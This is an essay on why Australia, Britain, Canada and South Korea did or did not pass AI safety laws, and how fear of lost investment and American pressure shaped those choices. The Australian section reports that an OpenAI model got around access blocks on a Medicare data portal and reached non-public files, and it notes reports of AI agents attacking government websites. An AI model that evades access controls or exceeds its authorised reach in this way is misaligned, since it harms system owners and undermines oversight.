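In the most abrupt withdrawal of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for everyone in response to an American export-control order issued on 12 June, not on its own initiative. An October analysis in the legal journal Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, dates their return to 1 July.

No middle power's regulation provoked the order, so it was not home-state pressure of the kind that ended Canada's digital tax, but it still bears on what a government should give up to attract investment. *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* (Hogg, 2026) treats the "off switch" as an investment risk for provinces that are betting on data centres. If Washington blocks a model, an Alberta data centre that runs it has less to sell, and hosting the data centre does not entitle Canadians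 to use the model. A country that weakened a safety rule to attract an inference centre could get the centre and still lose access to the model.

A developer that cuts off a country loses its revenue there and alarms its customers elsewhere. The US government would not face either consequence directly, and it has shown that it can act within days. For a middle power worried about access, the US government is the more plausible source of a cut-off, and conceding to the developer would not prevent it.

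## Did fear of losing investment change Australia's AI safety rules?

Australia proposed binding AI safety rules in 2024, dropped them in 2025 and promised new ones in November 2026. The government wanted foreign AI investment the whole time, so that wish alone can't explain why it dropped the rules and then promised new ones. It may still have influenced which rules the government promised.

### The guardrails of 2024

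In January 2024 the government concluded from a public consultation that existing laws did not do enough to prevent AI from causing harm. That September the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. "Australians want stronger protections on AI, we've heard that, we've listened," he said in a release from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024).

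Under the proposal, a bank that used AI to decide on loans, for example, would have had to assess the risks, check its data, test the system before and after launch, let a person overrule it, keep records, and certify that it complied. Applicants would have had a right to know that AI was involved and to challenge the result. Whether a use counted as high-risk depended on how badly it could damage people's rights, health or legal position. The proposal also covered every general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses in advance. Frontier developers would therefore have had duties in Australia even if they trained their models elsewhere.

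Husic left open whether Parliament would amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework for existing regulators to apply, or pass a single AI Act. The consultation lasted four weeks and closed on 4 October. In November a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for the whole economy that would explicitly count large language models as high-risk.

At this stage the government presented safety as good for investment. On the same day as the proposal, it published a voluntary standard that companies could follow immediately. The department said this guidance would help Australian businesses attract investment.

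### Advice to pause

Labor won the May 2025 election, but Husic lost his cabinet post soon afterwards. Tim Ayres took over the portfolio, and Husic kept arguing for an AI Act from the backbench.

Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI* reports that in August the commission advised the government to pause the guardrails while it reviewed existing rules for gaps. The commission said new AI-specific rules should be a last resort. Its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, warned that "poorly designed regulation could stifle the adoption and development of AI". The commission estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over a decade.

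Most of that gain would come from Australian companies using AI. If a testing rule slowed adoption by a hospital or a building firm, productivity would suffer, but neither could move abroad. The commission's worry fits Lindblom's broad argument that governments depend on private decisions to invest, but it has much less to do with the threat of capital moving abroad.

The advice drew criticism, including from The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia*, which accepted that looking for gaps was important but argued that delaying safeguards could expose people to significant harm. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, wanted a "sensible middle path", which both sides could claim to be following.

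### A plan without guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), released on 2 December, did not adopt the guardrails. Existing laws would remain the basis for regulating AI, and each regulator would handle AI in its own field. The medicines regulator, for example, would continue to oversee AI in medical devices. The plan promised targeted new laws where needed and an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators.

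In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) replied to the Senate committee, 16 months after the committee's report. It repeated the plan's approach and said the institute "will not be a regulator". The institute received A$29.8 million over four years.

The plan refers to investment throughout. It reports that between 2023 and 2025 companies announced Australian data-centre projects that could grow to more than A$100 billion, and it describes the government's role partly as setting the right conditions "to attract and direct investment". These passages suggest structural power, but the four tests from the theory section give more mixed results.

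Fear of losing investment can explain Australia's retreat from AI guardrails only if the government wanted them, which is partly true. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, wanted guardrails and published a detailed proposal, but cabinet never chose a legal form for them and his successor never adopted the proposal as his own. Some of the retreat may reflect the change of minister.

The evidence on the order of events is inconclusive. The official documents justify relying on existing law by citing its strength and the cost of bad regulation, and they name no investor who might leave. But Scott Farquhar of the Tech Council had already lobbied for a copyright exception in July 2025 and attended the treasurer's productivity roundtable in August, four months before the plan. Officials' beliefs about investment by December could have come from him or from others like him.

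The second test is whether the government conceded where companies could move their investment elsewhere, and the result counts against structural power. The guardrails would have applied wherever Australians used AI, so a developer could not have avoided them by building its data centre in Malaysia. Many of the organisations facing the cost were Australian banks, hospitals and employers. Technology companies did openly tie the copyright exception to where they would build, yet the plan confirmed that the government had ruled it out. If ministers had mainly feared losing data centres, copyright should have been their first concession.

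The third test is whether rules that no lobby opposed also weakened. This period has no clean example, but the government did treat other technology rules unevenly. It made sharing sexual deepfakes without consent a crime in 2024, which imposed no costs on AI investors. Parliament also banned under-16s from social media that year, over the objections of some of the richest American companies. Broader duties moved slowly. Ministers had been promising a digital duty of care and a second round of privacy reform since 2024, and Fraser (2026), a legal scholar, lists both among the government's priorities in July 2026. This pattern suggests that the government acts quickly on specific harms that anger parents and voters, and slowly on general duties for business, whether or not the business can leave.

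The plan's own explanation also has some support. An earlier Treasury review of part of the existing law found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for other goods, and recommended only minor clarifications. But a finding about faulty products is little evidence that existing law can deal with a model that breaks into a computer system.

### What Albanese offered investors in July

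By March 2026 the government had published voluntary expectations for large data centres. As an incentive, companies that met them might get coordinated approvals from federal and state governments. On 15 July Albanese announced that he would make the expectations "clear, consistent and mandatory".

His remark about missing out on investment "altogether" comes in the middle of this announcement, just after he promised to consult industry and "our trading partners" on a framework for faster decisions. He then said the aim was flexibility, so that officials would not have to "contemplate every modification". In context, the remark is mostly about how detailed the law should be. A law that tried to anticipate every risk would need constant amendment, and companies might build elsewhere while they waited. The same argument is also a reason to leave some risks out of the law, but he did not say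 which, so nobody can tell whether he gave up a particular rule.

In the passage about land and energy, Albanese argued the opposite. AI needs a "physical, material footprint", so Australia can set the terms, but it has to do so now. "We cannot revisit this issue after companies have built whatever they want," he said. This reverses the obsolescing bargain, in which a government gains power once a company has made an investment it can't easily withdraw. He has a good point about the rules he was describing, because the government can't move a finished data centre out of a suburb, and it is much easier to demand a new power supply before connecting a campus than after the neighbours' bills have gone up. For a duty to report safety incidents, waiting would do little harm, and a company with a large campus in Queensland would probably be easier to regulate than one without.

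The terms themselves are demanding. The standards would cover data centres from 30 megawatts. Their owners would have to:

- underwrite new electricity supply, including backup for when wind and solar fall short
- put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out
- pay the full cost of their grid connection and any extra water infrastructure
- use as little water as possible
- cut their power use when the grid needs it, according to the media release from Albanese and his ministers

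A data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. Solar farms in Australia average roughly a quarter of their maximum output, so matching that demand over a year would take about 400 megawatts of panels, not counting backup. The owner could use or sell the electricity, so the net cost would be much lower than the price of the panels, but it would still be a large commitment to make before the data centre opens.

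The narrow version of structural power predicts that a government will be most careful with rules that mobile investors can escape. A company can avoid all of these rules by building in another country. Yet ministers promised to make them compulsory within four months of publishing them as expectations, while also courting Anthropic and OpenAI. Voters notice household power bills and water, and that explains the promise better than any theory of business power. Albanese also argued that a single national framework with quicker approvals would make Australia more attractive. If he is right, the companies would get something in return for the cost, and the evidence against structural power is weaker than it looks.

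The standards required less on safety. Companies would have to meet safety baselines and report incidents only if they trained models in Australia, and no frontier developer was doing so. A company that trained its model abroad could sell it to Australians without meeting either requirement. Albanese planned to introduce the legislation in early 2027.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June, almost four weeks before the speech, an OpenAI model broke into a government website while researching public spending on medicines. It got around blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal linked to the public health insurance system, and reached files that were not public. Australian officials learned of it only in September.

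The direct harm was small. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the model obtained no personal details. According to the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, the data was aggregated and the government has since published it. Ministers were angry about the break-in and the delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model misused the internet, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This suggests the model was still in training when it reached the portal. The July standards would not have covered the model, because OpenAI trains its models abroad.

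The breach also damaged the argument that existing law was enough. The government had spent ten months saying that established laws were the foundation of its approach to AI. Several Australian AI experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

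Australia was already moving towards stricter AI rules before anyone in Canberra knew about the breach. On 10 July the assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, indicated that the government was considering new regulatory powers and stronger enforcement, according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) by the independent MP Kate Chaney. He separated everyday harms, such as a chatbot unsafe for children, from frontier risks. Parliament created its joint committee on AI on 20 August, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). The government probably already wanted to regulate AI, and the breach gave it a reason to regulate models trained in other countries.

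### Six duties for frontier developers

On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies, which the government defines as developers of the most advanced models. They would have to:

- maintain security controls during development and after release
- manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
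- comply with updated standards as the technology changes

The AI Safety Institute would run the evaluations, and the new regulator could impose significant penalties. According to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (Associated Press, 2026), the standards would apply to all frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. That wording extends the rules beyond Australia's borders, as the proposals compared below show.

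| Proposal | Who would have to comply | Would it reach a model trained abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, September 2024 | Developers and users of high-risk AI and general-purpose models | Yes, through its use in Australia |
| Data-centre standards, July 2026 | Owners of large data centres | No |
| Safety rules for local training, July 2026 | Companies that train models in Australia | No |
| Early access for security agencies, proposed by the joint committee in October 2026 | Companies that train models in Australia | No |
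| Duties on frontier developers, November 2026 | Frontier companies that operate in Australia | Yes, depending on what "operate" means |

The definition of "operate" will determine how much force a developer's threat to leave has. If it covers any company that sells to Australians, a developer can't escape the law by building elsewhere. If it covers only companies with an office or a data centre in the country, a developer could avoid the duties by closing its office and serving Australians from Oregon. The law would then discourage investment, which is the outcome ministers fear.

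The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned in September, but some of the most important commit officials only to considering a change. For example, officials will consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as well as cyber incidents. They will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model causes harm that its company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent.

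### Why didn't the companies resist?

AI developers had accepted part of the plan in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry on 6 October that they would welcome rules on reporting data breaches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic Tell Australia They Would Welcome Data Breach Rules* (2026). OpenAI had admitted a few weeks earlier that it took three months to report a breach, which left it in a weak position to object.

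The duties are also fairly cheap for the companies most likely to face them, because the leading American developers already publish safety frameworks and let outside bodies test some of their models. The government has published no estimate of compliance costs, but reporting an incident to it costs far less than building a solar farm. Hacker and Pierson's version of structural power predicts that companies will put up little resistance to a rule like this and that officials will have little fear of losing investment.

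The final duty could be the most expensive because it commits companies to standards that don't exist yet. Its cost will depend largely on how much notice companies get of changes to those standards.

In October, the joint committee asked the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The six duties instead require companies to admit evaluators, which is less intrusive, and do not require companies to get a licence to train or release a model. Ministers may have left out the stronger options to avoid deterring investors, or because they doubted that Australia could enforce them against a laboratory in San Francisco.

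It is also unclear who would do the testing. The institute had only recently appointed its general manager when Fraser wrote in July. The plan relies on skilled people, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?"

### The four tests, a second time

The government had not retreated in November, so the tests have to run in reverse, to check whether what held ministers back in 2025 had gone away.

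News of Anthropic's Queensland lease broke in September, the same month the government learned of the breach. That month, Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) reported that the country's cyber chief was pressing Anthropic and OpenAI. Ministers announced stricter rules even though more AI investment was at stake than a year earlier and the companies' alternatives abroad were no worse.

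OpenAI's standing and the public mood had changed. The fourth test looks for a moment when a company loses political influence while its investment plans stay the same, and this comes close. The result suggests that lobbying, or complacency about the risk, had held the government back more than fear of losing projects. But a scandal also makes voters demand action, so the effect of OpenAI's lost influence is hard to separate from the effect of public pressure. The breach also involved Medicare, which Albanese had praised in July as a symbol of what Australia can build for itself, and a breach at an obscure agency might not have had the same effect.

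The break-in exposed only aggregated data, which should not have been enough to change ministers' minds if they had believed that safety rules would cost the country billions of dollars. Their fear of losing investment must therefore have been fairly weak, at least for this kind of rule.

### Rival explanations

A wish to stay on good terms with Washington could explain some of Australia's caution in 2025. That February, US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that foreign governments should not be "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Albanese's promise to consult trading partners on the standards fits this explanation. But Australia signed the summit's declaration, which the United States refused to sign, and went ahead with the social media ban. By November 2026 Washington had also begun to control model releases itself, as its June order to Anthropic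 showed, so a foreign duty to test models was less provocative than it would have been a year earlier. Settling the question would require the diplomatic correspondence.

Lobbying probably mattered, but there is little public evidence about its effect on the guardrails. Companies and business groups had access to ministers throughout 2025, as did unions, which wanted tougher rules. Releasing officials' emails about the guardrails, as was done for copyright, would help a great deal.

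Confidence in existing law and worry about productivity are the best-supported explanations for the December 2025 decision. Both appear in the commission's advice, the plan and the reply to the Senate, and they explain why the government dropped duties that fell largely on Australian organisations unable to move abroad. Confidence in existing law also explains the timing of the return, since the breach was the first prominent case in which that law seemed not to work. Concern about investment was probably a supporting reason, making ministers more willing to accept advice that already suited them.

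### A limit or a refutation?

The November plan contradicts the claim that a country dependent on foreign AI investment cannot impose binding safety duties on the investors, since Australia has at least promised to do so. The plan is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the threat of lost investment deters rules that are expensive and that a company can escape by building elsewhere. The six duties are probably not expensive, and companies probably could not escape them by building elsewhere if "operate" includes sales. The July energy rules test the narrower claim better, because they are expensive and avoidable in this way, and the government announced them anyway. But they cover electricity and water, and no Australian government has yet proposed a safety rule with both features.

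The plan could also shrink before it becomes law. On 10 November the government promised more consultation but gave no date for the legislation and no figures for the penalties. The joint committee's final report, tabled two weeks later, also backed a safety regulator and recommended a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee AI. The report made more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Rudd lost his mining tax during the long delay between its announcement and its start, so a long consultation carries some risk.

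If fear of losing investment does weaken the plan, it will most likely do so during drafting, when few voters will be watching. The government could let companies test their own models, give them months to report an incident, or exempt those that serve Australia from abroad. The proposal most worth following is the "failure to prevent" offence, which would expose a company to prosecution for what its model does. No developer is likely to welcome that, but Burke has argued publicly for a change of that kind. If the offence disappears from the bill, the consultation papers should show whether ministers gave a legal or an economic reason.

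## Why did Britain and Canada delay AI safety laws while South Korea passed one?

Australia's cabinet never settled on a legal form for the guardrails it dropped, so it is hard to say how much ministers gave up. Britain's Labour Party had made a firmer commitment in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By December 2026 the Labour government had passed no such law, and a cabinet minister was arguing against one on television.

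### The British bill that never appeared

Labour planned a short bill requiring developers to hand over AI models for testing by the AI Safety Institute, which the previous government had set up in 2023 and Labour later renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute was already testing models that developers handed over voluntarily. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he expected to legislate within a year.

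In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer. Two Labour sources linked the delay to Donald Trump's return to office and to ministers' reluctance to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported a longer delay, because Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would also cover copyright. That pushed the bill past the next King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws. That speech, in May 2026, included no AI bill.

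This evidence is thin. The sources were unnamed and may not have been present when ministers decided. They also gave two motives, pleasing Washington and attracting American data centres, and either would have led ministers to the same decision. Publicly, the government kept saying that it was refining its proposals and would legislate. The copyright explanation is also plausible, since tying a safety bill to the most heated technology dispute in parliament was bound to slow it down.

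The content of the British bill also makes fear of lost investment a less likely explanation for the delay. Developers could not have escaped a duty to test models sold in Britain by building them in France, and the duty would have cost them little at first because they were already cooperating. By Hacker and Pierson's reasoning, ministers should have had little to fear from such a rule. Developers may have worried that it would lead to a power to delay launches, or that other countries would copy it. Ministers may also have cared less about this rule than about investors' general impression of Britain, as in Block's account of business confidence.

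### The agreement with Washington

In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it, including £22 billion from Microsoft and £5 billion from Google. British ministers had delayed the AI bill months earlier, so the deal can't have caused the delay, though the hope of one might have.

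The memorandum created no legal duties and was to take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade deal. That condition made it easy for Washington to suspend the memorandum in December 2025, but Britain still wanted it. At a Joint Committee on Human Rights evidence session in February 2026, Lord Rook asked about rumours that Britain's eagerness for the agreement was cutting it off from other countries (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that the United States was a key ally and listed the other governments he had been meeting.

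The AI bill did not return after this agreement was suspended, but that is only weak evidence that ministers had reasons for shelving it other than winning the agreement. A government hoping to revive a deal has as much reason to avoid offending the other side as one hoping to sign it.

### Why OpenAI paused Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK in the same week as the agreement. The British company Nscale would supply the computing capacity, and OpenAI would rent up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, perhaps rising to 31,000. One site was near Newcastle, in an area the government had named an AI growth zone, which gets faster planning and grid connections.

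In April 2026 OpenAI put the project on hold, blaming the cost of energy and regulation. It said it would go ahead when conditions suited long-term investment. The complaint about energy is easy to understand, because British industry pays some of the highest electricity prices in the rich world. OpenAI was less clear about what it meant by regulation. It can't have meant a frontier safety law, because Britain had none. But three weeks earlier the government had abandoned its plan for a copyright exception, which OpenAI had also disliked in the form proposed.

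Britain delayed its safety bill, and if the unnamed sources were right, it did so partly to stay attractive to investors. It still lost the project, at least for a time. The delay may have helped with other projects. Narayan told MPs in July that the growth zones had brought in more than £28 billion of private investment with almost no public money, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Nobody knows how much of that investment a testing duty would have put at risk.

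### From losing investment to losing the models

Ministers' public reasons changed during 2026. In February Narayan defended regulating AI sector by sector and told the Joint Committee on Human Rights he had seen no reason to change the institute's legal status. He was pleased that international debate had moved from distant dangers to harms people already suffer. He also conceded that he had not seen a single analysis of the gaps in existing law, which MPs had requested in 2023. Taken at face value, his answers are enough to explain the missing bill without considering investors or Trump, because he did not think Britain needed one.

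By July he was calling the dangers of advanced AI "the single most important set of risks for our country", but he still questioned the case for a legal duty, without ruling one out. He told the Business and Trade Committee that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained models before their release by passing a law. Britain had obtained them from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI because its testers were good. Because this arrangement worked, any change had to be judged by whether Britain would still get the models. He called this access "very tenuous", and accepted that Britain's failure to grow such companies "does limit the policy space that we have".

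*Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that the difficulty would come if Britain legislated and "lost access to the frontier models". He also said that testing before release should not become a legal duty because that would be counter-productive. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that legislation is "not as easy" as that.

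Reynolds's statement is far better evidence of anticipatory restraint than the briefings of 2025, because a named minister has said that Britain should not adopt a rule given how others might react to it. But Reynolds was talking about access to products, while the theory of structural power is about investment. A country could have every data centre it wanted and still fear being cut off from products.

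### Is that fear reasonable?

Britain could lose two kinds of access to AI models. Its companies and hospitals want to use a model when it goes on sale, and its AI Security Institute wants to examine it beforehand.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece critical of regulation, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. Smith attributes the British delays to regulatory friction. But the EU has binding duties on developers of general-purpose models and Britain has none, so the gap of four percentage points is a better, though rough, guide to how many releases a frontier law might delay or prevent. Even that gap probably overstates the effect, because the EU also has stricter rules on data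 and large platforms.

The institute's early access is more fragile, since a developer could stop sharing unfinished models without losing any British customers. It would lose some goodwill and free testing by more than 100 specialists. Washington could also end the access. Constantin relays a report in *The Guardian* that officials feared the institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator.

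However, this access has not been secure, even though Britain has not passed a frontier law. In July the chair of the Business and Trade Committee, Liam Byrne, noted that the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement of 12 October, describes weeks of work with the developers and the American government to "retain" the institute's access.

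MPs also doubt how much the voluntary arrangement achieves. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, said the institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for two Anthropic models because the testing window was so short. Narayan disputed this and offered to show the committee the full evaluations. In November the same committee, by then called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's safety framework. These include the lack of legal powers to obtain models, require incident reports or halt a release, and the committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees none of these things.

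Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, but their disagreement is about who would give way. A developer that refused to be tested would lose its British revenue, which is worth much more to it than avoiding the inconvenience of a test. If the American government told the developer to refuse, that calculation would no longer matter.

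### A smaller law through another bill

In October the government used a bill already in the House of Lords, on the cyber security of essential services, to take some powers over AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment of 19 October as a limited way to understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and consultation. Smith reads it much more broadly, as meaning that if an energy company or a data centre uses a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems, make it run its own tests and punish it for refusing.

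Both descriptions could be accurate, since a government can use a broad power cautiously at first. The clause depends on what essential services buy and places no general condition on releasing a model, so it is compatible with what Reynolds said in December. But the government would probably not have proposed it if it were convinced that any legal power over American developers would make them withhold their models.

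A government reorganisation also slowed Britain down in 2026. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how Andy Burnham, on becoming prime minister in July, spread responsibility for technology across departments. According to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026), parts of the abolished technology department had still not been reassigned in September. The reorganisation can explain delays that autumn, but not those of the previous two years.

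*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan also told a party conference event that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law made training a frontier model illegal, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that Narayan had overstated the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed work risks being sued but in most cases commits no crime. Narayan also overlooked the purpose of Labour's bill, which was to test models that British people use, almost all of them trained abroad.

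Burnham, meanwhile, wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to begin work on a global code for AI. This is a sensible response to the fear that a country will suffer if it legislates alone, but it also postpones any duty until other governments agree.

### Canada's bill ran out of time

Canada came closer than Britain to passing a law. In June 2022 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced Bill C-27, which contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and two proposed privacy laws. The AI act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm and bias. Companies that broke these rules could have been fined up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, and up to 5% for the worst offences.

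The bill had serious defects:

- It left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so nobody could tell whom it covered.
- The government had held no public consultation before introducing it.
- The commissioner enforcing it would have worked inside Champagne's own ministry, which also promoted the AI industry.
- It exempted federal departments.

OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the bill was introduced, and in November 2023 Champagne had to propose amendments covering general-purpose models. Dozens of civil-society groups and unions wanted MPs to withdraw the Act and start again, while large technology companies wanted narrower definitions. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, urged MPs to improve the Act and pass it quickly.

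The committee was still working through the privacy sections in 2024 and never reached a vote on the AI part. From late September, an argument over documents about a green-technology fund blocked most other business in the House of Commons, where the Liberals had no majority. On 6 January 2025, Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and suspended Parliament, which ended every unfinished government bill.

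None of this points to fear of lost investment. The companies did warn that Canada would be out of step with its trading partners, but the government kept the bill for two and a half years and was amending it to cover more systems. Microsoft says it is spending C$19 billion in Canada between 2023 and 2027, a period that began while the bill was before Parliament. (It may have expected the final version to be mild.)

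The next government did not revive the Act. Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025 and appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said the country would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and concentrate on the economic benefits. Canada kept a voluntary code for developers and a small AI safety institute, and the government promised a new privacy law. Solomon also doubted that Canada could usefully regulate alone. He may have taken this position because he feared losing investment, but he may also have been responding to the failure of a bad bill or wanted Canadian companies to adopt AI faster. By then Canada was also in a trade war with the United States, and in June 2025 it withdrew its digital services tax to restart talks.

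Two incidents in 2026 tested this approach. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. Ministers summoned the company, which then changed its rules on when to alert police. The reports of AI agents attacking government websites followed in September and October, and Breese lists Canada among the affected countries, along with Australia and the United States. Australia announced binding obligations within two months of learning about its own breach, but Canada had not passed a replacement for the 2022 bill by early December. The Canadian government was negotiating over American tariffs that autumn, which may have made it reluctant to impose new obligations on American developers. This is an inference from the timing, and without a draft bill the government would have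 struggled to act quickly anyway.

### What South Korea's law requires

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, 11 days before Trudeau suspended Canada's Parliament. South Korea was in a much deeper crisis than Canada, since the Assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol less than two weeks earlier for declaring martial law. Members still approved the Act by 260 votes to one, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

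Much of the Act supports the industry. It gives the government a legal basis for funding research, data centres and AI clusters, and for its national AI committee and safety institute. This helps explain the lopsided vote. The duties are these:

- Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI, and label realistic generated images, audio and video.
- Operators of high-impact AI, such as systems for screening loans, hiring staff or running medical devices, must manage risks, keep records, explain results and have a person supervise the system.
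- Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a plan for safety incidents.
- Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative.

The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly US$20,000. The science ministry also promised not to impose fines until at least January 2027. When the Act took effect, the ministry knew of no Korean model large enough to be covered by the safety duty for the biggest models.

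Start-ups still complained that they could not tell whether their products counted as high-impact. In a survey by the Startup Alliance, a Korean industry body, nearly all respondents had made no formal preparations. Korean companies also objected that regulators would find it easier to enforce the Act against them than against Google or OpenAI. Civil-society groups thought the Act did too little to protect people affected by AI. The government responded with the grace period and a help desk, and left the Act in force.

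South Korea depends less on foreign AI companies than Britain or Canada does. Naver, LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage build large models, and the government has paid for computing power so that selected Korean teams can develop more. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need, so the American industry also depends on South Korea. The low figure for private AI investment given earlier is misleading because it leaves out what conglomerates spend from their own budgets.

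South Korea still wants foreign data centres. In October 2025, ten months after the Assembly passed the Act, Amazon's cloud division announced that it would invest another US$5 billion there by 2031. The Act didn't deter Amazon, as one would expect of a law with a US$20,000 fine.

The United States has also pressed South Korea hard on technology rules, but mostly over a plan to regulate dominant online platforms rather than over its AI Act. The platform plan directly threatened the profits of Google and Apple, and it stalled. In a joint statement in November 2025, South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its digital laws. It kept its AI Act despite the same tariff threats.

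### How the three cases compare

| | Britain | Canada | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on foreign AI investment | High; also relies on early access to American models | High | Moderate |
| Domestic industry | Strong research, but its leading laboratory, Google DeepMind, is American-owned | One notable developer of large models, Cohere, and strong research institutes | Several model developers and the main makers of AI memory chips |
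| Home-state pressure | Suspended technology agreement; tariff threats over digital tax | Heavy tariffs; digital tax withdrawn | Tariff threats, aimed mainly at platform rules |
| Law adopted by early December 2026 | No frontier law; narrower powers proposed in a cyber security bill | None; 2022 bill died in January 2025 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, with fines delayed |

South Korea has the strongest domestic AI industry of the three countries and is the only one to have passed a law, which fits the theory that dependence on foreign companies holds governments back. But there are other explanations. South Korea's law also had the lowest penalties of the three, and most of it was a plan to promote AI. Canada's bill could have cost a company billions of dollars, but it failed for reasons that had little to do with its penalties. Domestic developers also don't necessarily make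 a country readier to regulate, because they employ local voters and have access to ministers. South Korean developers were among the Act's loudest critics.

The US government put pressure on all three countries, so pressure alone can't explain why only South Korea passed a law, but the policies it targeted might. Washington attacked Korean platform rules and British and Canadian digital taxes, all of which would have cost American companies money. The Korean plan stalled and Canada withdrew its tax, though Britain kept its own. A British AI testing requirement would have cost those companies much less, and there is no public record of the Americans demanding that ministers drop it. If Washington was the reason Britain delayed, ministers were guessing what it would dislike.

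Britain, Canada and South Korea all let developers train frontier models without a licence, so comparing the three can't show whether fear of losing investment explains why they don't require one.

Australia is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that a strong domestic industry makes the difference. It has fewer AI companies than Britain, Canada or South Korea and wants foreign data centres at least as much, yet in November it promised binding duties that include independent evaluation. Unlike Britain, Australia had seen an American model break into its health insurance system's data portal, and it had no long-established early access to frontier models to lose. Britain's institute has been so successful at getting voluntary access to models that ministers now treat that access as something a law could destroy.

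Australia may therefore provide a test of Reynolds's argument. If its proposed duties become law and developers still release models there as promptly as in Britain, his main reason for not legislating will be hard to defend. If developers start withholding models from Australia, he will have a first example to support his argument.

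## Which coalitions can offset the threat?

Australia promised binding duties after a break-in that ministers had to explain in public, while Britain's bill was delayed and few people noticed. Both cases fit political scientist Pepper Culpepper's theory that business has more influence over policy when the public is paying little attention.

### When few voters are watching

His book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, particularly whether the law allows a takeover that the target company's managers oppose. Takeovers can eliminate thousands of jobs, but hardly anyone follows takeover law, so political parties mostly ignore it. Organised managers shaped the rules instead, because they had better lobbyists and politicians deferred to their expertise.

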